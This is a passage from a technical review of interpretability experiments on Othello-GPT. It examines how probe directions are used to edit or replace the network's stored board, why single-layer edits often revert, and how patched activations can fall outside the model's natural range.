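If the probe assigns a probability near 1 to "yours" and the target is "mine", the step adds roughly the "mine" direction minus the "yours" direction. Repeated steps move the vector along nearly the same line until the probe's prediction becomes uncertain. With a nonlinear probe, the direction can change at every step, which gives the method more ways to reach an unnatural solution.

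The simpler edit worked at least as well, as these average errors from Nanda and colleagues show:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disc flipped | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| One disc erased | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| One square changed, after move 30 | 1.988 | not reported | 0.112 |

In late positions, the edit removed 94% of the error, slightly less than the 96% it removed for flips in the main test. It might have failed there, because the network often seems to compute the right moves before it computes the right board. Any shortcuts the network uses in these positions don't override the stored board.

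Nanda and colleagues also tested the signal that marks discs flipped by the latest move. For one of these discs, they subtracted its "flipped" direction instead of adding a colour. The error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a reduction of 71%. Removing the signal therefore does not fully restore the disc's previous colour.

Lee and colleagues repeated the vector edit on 1,000 new positions and scored it more strictly. They counted every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction, so a mixture of two boards would show up as errors. The errors were still close to zero, even when the edit changed several squares at once. However, they tried ten strengths per square, in every combination, for each position, so the result shows that some strength usually works, but not that it could be chosen in advance.

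### Why one edit may not last

All of these vector edits act on every layer. Chawla, Hall and Lovato also edited all eight layers of their networks in *MetaOthello*, and note that this may push the activations further than necessary. Nanda and colleagues varied the set of edited layers and found that the predictions change properly only when the set is large enough, for which they offer two explanations.

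#### Leftover information

Information from earlier layers stays in the residual stream, and later layers keep using it. An edit at layer 5 changes one square's direction in one vector, leaving the rest of that vector and every vector in the earlier columns unchanged.

Li and colleagues had already pointed to the earlier columns. The heads that copy colours can restore the old board from those columns, even if no part of the model detects the edit.

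Li, Viégas and Wattenberg develop this argument in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Controlling everything that later layers receive would require editing a complete cut through the network, meaning a set of activations that all information must pass through to reach the output. At layer 5, the complete cut is the vectors in all the columns. The last column alone is a complete cut only at layer 8, where it is too late to change the moves. Editing the last column at several layers compensates for the incomplete cut by overwriting the old information each time it comes back.

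They conclude that a researcher may be able to read a board at one layer but need to edit several layers to control it. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which many layers write parts of the board while others are already using it. They also suggest that a future method that edits all the columns at a single layer could work better than editing only the last column.

Anyone using such a method would have to decide what to write into the earlier columns. An unreachable board, such as the one with a black disc on C6, has no consistent history to write there.

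#### Self-repair

The other explanation is self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, in which later layers partly undo a change made to earlier activations. Strictly, self-repair means that a later component acts differently because of the edit. With leftover information, later components can restore the old board while behaving exactly as before.

Nanda saw a possible example of self-repair in Othello-GPT. The last MLP seemed to lower one move's logit, but it lowered it less when a patch elsewhere disrupted the network, which partly offset the damage. Nanda suspected that training had built in redundancy. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the activations, so a network that relies on any single part performs worse during training.

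*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a more recent paper on language models, questions whether anything gets repaired in such cases. It proposes that the later component opposes the earlier one even in an undisturbed network. Removing the earlier component also removes what the later one was opposing, so the later one appears to compensate. The evidence comes from four chat models and a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, not from Othello. But Nanda's example fits this description, since the last MLP was already lowering the logit before the patch.

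The evidence favours leftover information over self-repair as the explanation for the disc on C4. The heads that copy colours provide a known mechanism for leftover information, while the evidence for self-repair is one informal observation about a logit. The old colour probably comes from the earlier columns rather than from a spare copy in the edited vector, since Singh and colleagues found no second linear copy of the board at layer 6. A direct test would be to edit the disc and then prevent later heads in the last column from reading the earlier columns. If the disc still changed back, the cause would have to be in the last column.

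In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) found the same ambiguity in a six-layer network for a six-by-six board. Zhang split each MLP's output into thousands of learned features and switched off nine of them at layer 5, all related to whether the opponent held a particular square. One move was legal only if the opponent did not hold that square, and the move's probability rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same kind of edit at layers 3 and 4 had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that either later layers restored the missing information or other features already carried it.

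Even after the successful edit, the model's predictions mixed the real board with the edited one. The combined probability of the two moves that were legal only on the real board fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%. This result comes from one position in one game.

### Edits at a single layer

A single edit can sometimes be enough. Nanda's first successful edits changed one vector at one layer. If $v$ is the probe's unit-length direction from "yours" to "mine" for a square, then $x \cdot v$ is the vector's coordinate along it. The edit reverses the sign of this coordinate and multiplies it by a chosen scale $s$:

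$$x' = x - (1 + s)\,(x \cdot v)\,v$$

The first example worked well with $s = 1$ at layer 5. Others needed different scales, and one that failed at layer 5 worked at layer 4. Newly legal moves also tended to get lower scores than moves that were already legal. In an unedited game, legal moves have log probabilities of about −2 (14%) and illegal moves about −11 (0.002%). An edit that raises a move from −11 to −4 makes it about 1,100 times as likely, but its probability is still only 2%.

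Baldwin got cleaner results in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*. Baldwin trained a new network with the same architecture on 5 million random games and added probe directions at layer 4 only. In one example, the edit flipped two discs at once. Moves that became illegal lost their probability, and newly legal moves became as probable as the other legal moves.

Baldwin also put a disc on a square where no one had played, again with nearly ideal results. This edit departs further from training than flipping a disc does, because in every training game a square outside the centre is empty if it is missing from the list of moves. After the edit, the later layers treated the square as occupied even though no move in the input had filled it.

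These successes are consistent with the finding that most edits need several layers. Nanda and Baldwin adjusted the strength of their edits and report individual examples, whereas the benchmark results are averages over 1,000 cases. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that one-layer edits also had an effect in the original experiment, though a weaker one. A strong enough edit at layer 4 may outweigh the old colour that later heads copy back.

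Hazineh and colleagues tested one-layer edits more systematically. They took a partial game with two possible next moves and ran the network on the game continued with the second move. At one layer, they changed the vector to encode the board that the first move would have produced, which usually means changing several squares. If the edit worked, the logits would resemble those from a normal run with the first move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.

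A network with four layers gave similar results, but in a one-layer network the edits had no effect. There, the edit comes after the only layer, so nothing remains that could turn a new board into new moves. The test therefore does not establish Hazineh and colleagues' conclusion that the one-layer network does not use its board to choose moves.

Baldwin also trained a network on a second set of games, in which each player usually chose the legal move nearest a favourite corner, and the network learned to predict this bias. Adding a direction for a different corner at one layer immediately disrupted the stored board, because a player's corner and the layout of the discs are closely related. Over the next layers, the board recovered and the predictions returned to normal. Editing several layers changed the network's top predicted move but never fully reversed the preference.

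### When changing A1 also changes B2

Adding a direction changes every part of the activation that overlaps with it. Baldwin turned a white disc on A1 black in a position where this should not have changed the legal moves. But the probe showed that B2 had turned black as well, and the network gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the one the edit had created.

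Two small vectors show how this happens. Suppose the activation has only two dimensions, and the directions from "yours" to "mine" for the two squares are

$$a = (1,\ 0) \ \text{ for A1}, \qquad b = (0.6,\ 0.8) \ \text{ for B2}$$

Both have length 1, and their overlap is $a \cdot b = 0.6$. This is larger than one would expect in a real network, but it makes the effect easy to see. A positive score means "mine" and a negative score means "yours". Let the activation be $x = (-2,\ 0.25)$. Then

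$$a \cdot x = -2, \qquad b \cdot x = (0.6)(-2) + (0.8)(0.25) = -1$$

Both discs belong to the opponent. To flip A1, add $4a$, which gives $x' = (2,\ 0.25)$. The new scores are

$$a \cdot x' = 2, \qquad b \cdot x' = 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$$

The edit changes A1 to "mine", but it also flips B2. An edit of strength $\alpha$ along $a$ adds $0.6\alpha$ to B2's score. B2 flips at about $\alpha = 1.67$, and A1 flips only once $\alpha$ exceeds 2, so no edit along $a$ flips A1 alone.

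The remedy is to add a vector that raises A1's score and has no overlap with $b$:

$$v = \frac{a - (a \cdot b)\,b}{1 - (a \cdot b)^2} = (1,\ -0.75), \qquad a \cdot v = 1, \qquad b \cdot v = 0$$

Adding $4v$ gives $(2,\ -2.75)$, with scores of 2 for A1 and −1 for B2, so only A1 has flipped. This edit has length 5 instead of 4, and the closer together the two directions lie, the longer the edit has to be. If they were identical, no edit could change one square without changing the other. Extending the calculation to all 64 squares gives a way to write a whole board into the vector at once, which Baldwin also tried.

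Baldwin could not tell where the overlap between A1 and B2 came from. The network itself may store neighbouring squares in overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned to use B2 as a clue to A1 because neighbouring discs often go together in real games. In the second case, the network's own direction for A1 would be cleaner than the probe's, and a better probe would solve the problem. Baldwin's probe directions do overlap most for adjacent squares. The shared structure that Lee and colleagues found suggests that game statistics account for only part of this pattern.

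Spillover into other squares seems to do little harm on average, since the plain vector edit gets only about five moves wrong per 100 flipped discs. Li and colleagues tried to prevent it by adding a penalty to their loss for changes to the other 63 squares. With edits starting at layer 5, the error on reachable boards was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, with no clear trend. Many squares don't affect which moves are legal, so an accidental flip often leaves the predictions unchanged.

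Larger edits should be more likely to fail, because the unwanted changes add up. Baldwin thought it clearly infeasible to flip ten or more discs by adding separate directions. Lee and colleagues' results with several squares are more encouraging, but each extra square multiplies the number of trials in their search by ten, so the search could not easily show whether an edit to ten squares would work.

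### Changing whose turn it is

Every "mine" or "yours" label depends on who is about to move, so editing the model's representation of the next player can affect every disc on the board without changing any square's direction. Baldwin trained probes that read the next player from the residual stream with more than 99% accuracy. The directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were almost exactly opposite.

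Baldwin then added the "Black to play" direction after layer 1 in a position where it was White's turn. The predictions changed to Black's legal moves, except that two illegal moves got the same high probability as the legal ones. The edit did not immediately change the stored board, but over the middle layers the labels changed until most of the board was correct from Black's point of view. The remaining mistakes in the board accounted for the two illegal moves.

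The later layers help this edit, but they work against an edit to a single disc. After layer 1, much of the board is still unfinished, and the layers that complete it use the stored turn to determine which discs are "mine". The rebuilt board is imperfect, probably because some labels already exist by then and the earlier columns still follow the original order of play. Even so, in a more complicated position, an edit after layer 3 produced a fairly coherent board.

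The turn edit worked consistently across many positions, except in the first several moves of a game. Editing layer 1 at twice the basic strength gave the lowest average error. Later layers needed stronger edits, as expected if more of the board is already labeled by then.

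## Replacing the whole stored board at one layer

Flipping many discs by adding one probe direction per disc is impractical, because each addition also shifts the probe's readings for other squares whose directions overlap with it. Baldwin instead calculated a single vector that gives all 64 squares their intended labels, and replaced the network's own vector at one layer with it. This whole-board substitution leaves nothing of the old vector, so if the predictions then fit the new board, the later layers must be taking the board from the inserted vector.

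### Writing a board into an activation vector

Baldwin worked with linear mine/yours/empty probes. The probe for one layer is a matrix $W$ with 512 columns and 192 rows, three for each square. Multiplying it by an activation vector gives 192 scores. The substitution runs this calculation backwards:

1. Run the network on a list of moves from one game, up to the chosen layer.
2. Pick a board from a second game.
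3. Choose 192 target scores that describe this board, three per square.
4. Multiply the target scores by the pseudo-inverse of $W$, which gives a vector of 512 numbers.
5. Overwrite the network's vector at the chosen layer with the new one.
6. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the predictions with the legal moves on the second game's board.

$W$ has no ordinary inverse because it is not square. Many activation vectors give the same 192 scores, and the pseudo-inverse picks the shortest of them. With target scores $s$ and linearly independent rows in $W$, the new vector is

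$$x_{\text{full}} = W^{+}s, \qquad W^{+} = W^{\top}\big(WW^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

The probe then gives exactly the target scores on all 64 squares, even though some directions overlap, such as those for A1 and B2, because the calculation accounts for every overlap.

Step 3 requires choosing scores, because a board supplies only a label for each square. Baldwin used the average log probabilities for each label across different positions, and called this probably the least rigorous part of the method. The choice matters because adding the same constant to all three scores for a square leaves the probe's probabilities unchanged but generally changes the vector that the pseudo-inverse produces. For example, scores of (0, −6, −6) and (4, −2, −2) for empty, mine and yours both give a 99.5% chance that the square is empty.

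Baldwin could instead have copied the second game's own vector, as in ordinary activation patching. That would also have carried over the latest move, the length of the game and whatever else the network had computed, so a change in the predictions would not have shown that the board was responsible. The calculated vector contains only what the board scores specify, but it is out of distribution.

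### What the replacement erases

Since 192 scores cannot fix 512 numbers, part of every activation vector has no effect on the probe. Any vector $x$ splits into a part that the scores determine and a part that they miss:

$$x = W^{+}Wx + \big(I - W^{+}W\big)x$$

Multiplying the second part by $W$ gives zero. The substitution discards both parts and puts in only a new first part. A minimal edit would make the smallest change to $x$ that produces the target scores:

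$$x_{\text{min}} = x + W^{+}(s - Wx)$$

The two results differ by exactly $(I - W^{+}W)x$, the part of the original vector that the probe misses.

A probe with two scores and an activation with three numbers are enough to show this. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (2,\ 1,\ 3), \qquad s = (-2,\ 4)$$

The scores for $x$ are 2 and 4, so the target reverses the first and leaves the second alone. The pseudo-inverse is

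$$W^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the two methods give

$$x_{\text{full}} = W^{+}(-2,\ 4) = (-2,\ 2,\ 2)$$
$$x_{\text{min}} = (2,\ 1,\ 3) + W^{+}(-4,\ 0) = (-2,\ 1,\ 3)$$

Both vectors have the scores −2 and 4. But the second score depends only on the sum of the last two numbers, and the full replacement splits that sum evenly between them. Suppose a later layer uses the third number minus the second. That difference is 2 in the original vector and the minimal edit, but 0 in the full replacement, even though the second score is the same in all three.

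In Othello-GPT, the probe misses at least 512 − 192 = 320 dimensions. The board probably needs fewer than 192 dimensions. Choosing among three labels takes only two differences between scores, and the four centre squares need only one each because they are never empty, for a total of 60 × 2 + 4 = 124 numbers. Lee and colleagues reduced their linear probe to its 120 most important dimensions and it still reached 99% accuracy, so the board seems to take up about a quarter of the vector.

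The rest of the vector includes information about the latest move and the length of the game and, in later layers, the first results of the search for legal moves. A full replacement deletes all of this except where it overlaps with the board's directions. It also deletes the separate signal for whose turn it is, but losing that signal should do little direct harm because the labels "mine" and "yours" already depend on who is about to move.

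Lee and colleagues also use a pseudo-inverse for some edits, but only to calculate the change for the chosen squares, and they add that change to the existing vector. The edited vectors keep most of their original content, so the near-zero error rates do not show whether the board's directions are enough by themselves.

### About 28,000 substitutions

In the example Baldwin illustrates, the network received the first 10 moves of one game, and its vector after layer 4 was replaced with a board from another game. The network's predictions clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the inserted board, though not every legal move got the right probability. Probes on the following layers gave a slightly noisy version of the inserted board.

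For a broader test, Baldwin paired every partial sequence from one game with every partial sequence from another and inserted the second game's board at different layers, about 28,000 times. Baldwin measured error as the probability the network gave to moves that were illegal on the inserted board. The baseline was the same error without the substitution.

| Where the board was inserted | Result |
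|---|---|
| Before layers 4 and 5 | The stored board mostly reverts to that of the real game |
| After layer 4 or 5 | Lowest error, with predictions largely fitting the inserted board |
| Later layers | Information needed to work out legal moves is missing |

The number of substitutions may overstate the evidence, because substitutions that share a game are not independent tests. If each game supplies 59 partial sequences, one pair of games gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 combinations, and trying each at eight layers gives 27,848 substitutions. A single pair could account for nearly the whole total. Baldwin describes the positions as randomised, so there may have been more pairs with fewer combinations from each.

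The baseline is also easier to beat than in single-square edits, where the two boards share most of their legal moves. Suppose the inserted board has 30 empty squares, of which 10 are legal moves. If the real game is unrelated, its predicted moves could fall on any of the 60 playable squares, and about 83% of the probability would go to moves that are illegal on the inserted board. A network that used only the empty squares from the inserted vector and spread its probability evenly over them would lower this to 67%. Only a drop below 67% would show that the network was also using the colours of the discs.

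The 10-move example suggests that the network uses the colours, because most empty squares are illegal that early in a game and the network still picked out the legal ones. To measure this across many positions, one could insert boards with the correct empty squares but shuffled colours. If the colours matter, the error should rise sharply.

### Why early substitutions revert

The inserted vector depends only on the target board and contains no information about the real game. When the real board reappears in later layers, the information must therefore have come through attention to earlier columns, the only other source in a transformer. Single-square edits are less conclusive, because a disc's old colour could also survive in the unedited part of the same vector.

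Baldwin writes that the new vector overwrites the residual stream after a layer, but doesn't specify in which columns. Two pieces of evidence suggest that it does so only in the last column. If it had replaced the vectors in every column, no information about the real game would have remained, and the board could not have reverted. Baldwin also attributes the noise after the layer 4 substitution to attention inputs from the real sequence.

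He et al. traced how their smaller Othello network updated its stored board in one game position, where White had just flipped a disc. Particular attention heads combined the board computed earlier with the current column's update for the latest move. If the last column's board were replaced with an unrelated one, heads like these would combine that board with the real game's earlier board.

The risk of reversion should therefore depend on how many such heads have yet to run. Hazineh and colleagues give the share of heads in each layer that attend to one player's moves. Multiplying these shares by eight heads per layer and adding up the layers after the substitution gives a rough count:

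| Board inserted after layer | Later heads that follow one player | Layers left to compute moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7 |
| 2 | 34 | 6 |
| 3 | 26 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The count comes from a different network than Baldwin's, and some of these heads may not copy colours. It still fits the results, because by layer 4 more than half of these heads have run, and four layers remain to turn the inserted board into moves.

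It is a little surprising that early substitutions revert so fully. A head that copies colours has to select every second column, using the vector in the last column. The inserted vector contains no information about how many moves came before, which should disrupt this selection. If the head attended equally to all columns, it would copy the same disc as "mine" from one column and "yours" from the next, and the two signals would tend to cancel. Empty squares have the same label for both players, so their signals would not cancel. An early substitution should therefore restore the empty squares more faithfully than the colours. Separate scores for the two would show this difference.

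### Why late substitutions fail

A substitution after layer 7 deletes what the move-predicting neurons in layers 6 and 7 have written to the last column, and only layer 8 is left to recompute it. The deleted information is probably what Baldwin found missing.

A minimal edit should fail because it would leave most of the move predictions from layers 6 and 7 in place, so the network would go on predicting moves for the real game. A full replacement should instead produce predictions that fit neither board. Running both edits at every layer would show how much of the move calculation the network has finished by each layer.

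Probe accuracy barely reflects this change. In Baldwin's network, it peaks at layer 6 and stays above 97% from layer 5 to layer 8. The substitution results suggest that choosing the layer with the most accurate probe would mean inserting the board too late.

A second test by Baldwin does show a change in the last layers. The layer 6 probe worked as well on the early layers as those layers' own probes did, but its accuracy dropped clearly on layers 7 and 8. Probes trained on other layers also did better on layer 6 vectors than on vectors from their own layers. The network seems to store the board in much the same format up to layer 6, and Baldwin suggests that the format may then change while the network computes the final moves.

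### Swapping only the last move

Hazineh and colleagues made smaller one-layer edits than Baldwin did. They replaced the board that results from one possible last move with the board that results from another, so all the earlier moves stay the same, as do the network's activations in the earlier columns.

This prevents earlier columns from reverting the change. If the researchers had copied the last column's real vector from a run with the other move, the later layers would have received the same inputs as in that run, and the predictions would have matched perfectly at every layer. With a calculated vector, the predictions can match less well only because the vector differs from the real one. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the probe's directions contain the information the later layers need, but it shows little about the relative influence of the last column and earlier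 ones.

#### Finding the replacement vector

Hazineh and colleagues describe using gradient descent to learn an inverse of the probe, a map from boards back to activations. A longer account of the project by Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, describes a separate search for each new vector:

$$z' = \arg\min_{z}\ \mathcal{L}\big(Wz + b,\ s'\big)$$

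Here $s'$ is the desired board, $b$ is a constant the probe adds to its scores, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. They replaced only the vector in the last column.

The starting point of this search determines how much of the original vector is kept. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $z$ is $W^{\top}$ times a vector of 192 numbers, so plain gradient descent moves $z$ only along combinations of the probe's rows and never changes the part of $z$ that the probe misses. With squared error in the small example above, a search from the original $(2, 1, 3)$ ends at $(-2, 1, 3)$, the minimal edit, while one from zeros ends at $(-2, 2, 2)$, the full replacement.

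Chiu and colleagues do not say where their search started, but it was probably the network's real activation, which would make their edits minimal. They report that edits in the last two layers hardly changed the logits. Only some rescaling and the unembedding come after layer 8, so deleting most of the vector there should have changed the logits a great deal.

#### Measuring success with cosine similarity

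To score an edit, Hazineh and colleagues compared the edited logits $a$ with the logits $b$ from a normal run on the other move:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

An edit's score was the gain over the similarity before the edit.

The measure makes it hard to compare different stages of the game, because most squares are illegal on both boards and raise the similarity even without an edit. Suppose illegal moves have a logit of −9 and legal moves a logit of 0. If each board has 10 legal moves and they share five, 45 squares are illegal on both. The similarity before the edit is then 45/50, or 0.90, so a perfect edit can add only 0.10. If each board has three legal moves and they share one, the starting similarity is 55/57, or about 0.96, and a perfect edit can add less than 0.04.

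Chiu and colleagues suspected such an effect, writing that the differences between stages of the game might come from comparing sparse and dense sets of logits rather than from the network. But the opening, like the late game, has few legal moves, so this effect alone does not explain why the edits worked best early in the game. The shorter paper's explanation, that the network relies less on the board in late positions, is hard to reconcile with the successful late-game edits by Nanda and colleagues. Those edits changed several layers, however, so late in the game the board could still be harder to control from a single layer.

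#### Networks with fewer layers

Edits in the last two layers also had little effect in a four-layer network, where they make up half the layers. In both networks, the stored board seems able to change the predicted moves only if at least two layers follow. Chiu and colleagues chose their examples of single-disc edits in the eight-layer network from layer 6, which has exactly two layers after it.

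The failed edits in the one-layer network fit this pattern. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the edits probably failed because the probe could be applied only to the last layer. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones. Even the smallest version, with one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time.

A fairer test of whether the one-layer network uses its stored board would change the vector after the attention heads and before the MLP, so that the MLP could still use the new board to compute moves.

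### From coherent predictions to locality

Baldwin had expected that replacing the whole vector would make the predictions incoherent. They stayed relatively coherent, and Baldwin took this as evidence that the network's board representation is local. The strength of the evidence depends on whether "local" means confined to particular directions, positions or layers.

The definitions in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* help to state what the substitution tests. Let $z$ be the activations at a layer, $g$ the probe that reads the board from them, and $f_2$ the rest of the network. The board is causally complete if the output depends on $z$ only through the board:

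$$f_2(z) = \varphi\big(g(z)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is some function from boards to outputs. A weaker condition applies only to a simplified output $h(f_2(z))$, such as the set of moves with a reasonably high probability. Whole-board substitution tests both conditions, because it sets $g(z)$ to the desired board and discards everything else in the vector. Baldwin's 10-move example fails the strict condition because the probabilities were not quite right, but it comes close to meeting the weaker one. The test is harder to pass than the definition requires, because $z$ should include all the columns, but the earlier ones still held the real game.

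#### Directions

The data best support locality by direction. After a substitution at layer 4 or 5, the new board can reach the later layers only through the probe's directions, and the predictions largely match that board. These directions are therefore enough to separate most legal moves from illegal ones.

The original vector may have held a second copy of the board. The substitution could not have detected this copy, because it would have deleted it along with the first. Other researchers searched for a second copy at layer 6 with another linear probe and found nothing, which makes a linear copy unlikely there. A minimal edit at the same layer would be a further check, because a second copy would survive the edit and shift the predictions back towards the real game.

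#### Positions

The support for locality by position is weaker and depends on the layer. At layers 4 and 5, the last column outweighs the boards in all the earlier columns. At earlier layers it does not, and the network recovers the real board from those columns. The board that the network uses is therefore spread over many positions at first and later becomes concentrated in the last one. Some concentration is inevitable because the prediction comes only from the last column after layer 8, but the substitutions suggest that much of it has happened by the middle of the network.

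An unusually long inserted vector could make this happen too early. The network rescales the stream before each layer uses it, so a long vector reduces the relative weight of everything that later heads add. The new board could then override the old one because of the vector's length, even if the heads were still copying the old board as usual. Comparing the lengths of inserted and normal vectors at the same layer would help rule this out.

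A stronger experiment would overwrite every column at one layer. This is possible here because a board from a real game has a history, which can be written into the earlier columns. If both games have the same length, a researcher could insert the second game's successive boards, one per column. This would rule out the first game as a source of any remaining errors, so they would have to come from the information that the pseudo-inverse leaves out or from the unusual vectors themselves.

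#### Layers

Probes read the board from later layers at least as well as from layers 4 and 5, so the data don't support the idea that the network stores it only in those two layers. Substitution works best at layers where most of the copying from earlier columns is over and enough layers remain to turn a new board into moves. These layers mark the window in which the network depends on the board in the last column. In the four-layer network, that window comes by layer 2, so its position depends on the network's depth.

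## Activations the model would never produce itself

Baldwin's inserted vectors hold a board and almost nothing else, unlike any vector Othello-GPT computes during a game. Training shaped the later layers to work on the vectors that games produce but did not constrain how they handle others, so both success and failure can mislead. If the predictions turn to noise, the network may still use the stored board and have failed only because the inserted vector was too long or lacked something else the network needs. Even if the predictions fit the new board, the vector may have triggered a computation that never runs in a real game.

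A patch is less likely to appear to work by accident in a board game than in many language experiments. Those experiments score a choice between two answers, which an unnatural activation can reverse by chance. On a board with 30 empty squares and 10 legal moves, there are about 30 million ways to pick 10 of the empty squares, so such an activation is unlikely to produce the right ten by accident. This protection is much weaker for a single-square edit, which may add only one legal move and remove another.

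### Where the replacement comes from

The source of a replacement determines how strange it is and what the experiment can show.

| Source of the replacement | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from a real run | Everything the network computed there for the donor | Does this vector carry the difference between the two inputs? |
| Built from a probe | The probe's labels, with or without the rest of the old vector | Are the directions the probe reads enough to set the output? |
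| Average over many inputs | What those inputs have in common | Does the output depend on anything specific to this input? |
| Zeros | Nothing | What breaks when this component contributes nothing? |
| Noise added to the input tokens | The tokens left alone | Which clean activations bring the answer back? |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer real donors, partly because the choice of donor determines which information changes. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a donor prompt that translates it into Italian helps to find where a model represents the language, while one about the Louvre helps to find where it represents the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, comes with a warning that zeros are out of distribution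 by construction.

An average of activations can also be a vector the model would never produce itself. A linear probe's score for an average vector is the average of its scores for the individual vectors. If the average is taken over many Othello positions, the probe's scores therefore show a square as partly mine, partly yours and partly empty, which is impossible on a real board.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice between noise and real inputs matters. In GPT-2 XL, they corrupted the subject of a factual prompt and then restored the clean activations of a few neighbouring MLPs. The largest effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high when they corrupted the subject with noise as when they swapped it for a similar one. In some arithmetic tasks, though, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak.

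Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". A few attention heads attend to the right name, giving it 0.58 of their attention on average in clean sentences. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, but noise split the heads' attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 of it after noise. Noise had therefore damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping tokens whenever possible.

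Swaps are harder in Othello than in ordinary sentences because changing one move in the middle of a game alters the flips that follow and can make later moves illegal, which puts the input itself out of distribution. A real donor activation has to come from a complete, legal game.

### Real numbers in unreal combinations

A patched vector can be unnatural even if every number in it comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that patching coordinate by coordinate will eventually produce a vector outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also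 measured the vectors produced by three common intervention methods on language models. For all three, these vectors differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

Copying a whole vector from another game can still create a combination of columns that the model would never produce itself. If the last column comes from one Othello game and the earlier columns from another, each vector occurs in a real game, but no single game produces all of them.

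Many departures from the natural range do no harm. If the next weights multiply a change by zero, for example, nothing downstream can depend on it. Grant and colleagues contrast this with changes that switch on a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is silent on all natural vectors. Their example is a small network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if any unit is active:

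$$\text{class A: } (1,0,1,0),\ (0,1,1,0) \qquad \text{class B: } (0,0,1,0),\ (0,0,1,1)$$

The third unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is 0 for all four vectors. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B vector becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit then computes $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, and the answer changes to A through a unit that no real A vector activates. The second B vector also changes to A, but through the first unit, which a real A vector activates. A score based only on the answers would count both as successes.

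When Grant and colleagues moved the first patched vector to the nearest point between the real A vectors, the third unit became inactive and the network's answer returned to B. They take this as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused the change. The check is weaker than it looks, because that nearest point is the average of the two A vectors, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and it activates none of the three units. The network would therefore not assign even this average of real A vectors to class A.

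A patch can also look harmless in one context and cause errors in another. In an extended version of the example, a separate context signal can change the answer to a third class. Normally the signal must be at least 1 to do this, but after the patch, anything above 0.75 is enough. For board models, this is a reason to trust averages over 1,000 positions more than one striking example.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training patches to stay close to natural vectors with the same intended content. In an artificial task with ten classes, this cut the distance between patched and natural vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Patches learned on one group of classes also transferred better to another group, and the training distance accounted for 73% of the variation in how well they transferred. The method reduces both harmless and harmful departures from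 natural vectors, and the researchers have no general test to tell them apart.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Overwriting a few chosen directions instead of a whole vector creates a more specific risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that copy only the coordinate along one unit-length direction $v$:

$$x' = x_{\text{rec}} + \big(v \cdot x_{\text{don}} - v \cdot x_{\text{rec}}\big)\,v$$

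Two dimensions are enough to show how this misleads. Let the first coordinate differ between the inputs but have no effect on the output. Call it disconnected. Let the second be 0 for every real input but change the output if anything sets it to another value. Call it dormant. The output equals the second coordinate, and the two vectors are

$$x_{\text{rec}} = (-1,\ 0), \qquad x_{\text{don}} = (1,\ 0)$$

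The output is 0 in both runs, so there is no difference in output for either coordinate to explain. Patching along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, still changes the output. The coordinates along $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(1, 1)$, which gives $x' = (0, 1)$ and raises the output to 1. The runs differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but $v$ includes both coordinates, so the patch also changes the dormant one. Copying the whole donor vector would have given $(1, 0)$ and left the output at 0.

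Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to choose the right name from two. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the ninth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. In the table, a fall of 100% means the patch removed the model's average preference for the right name.

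| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
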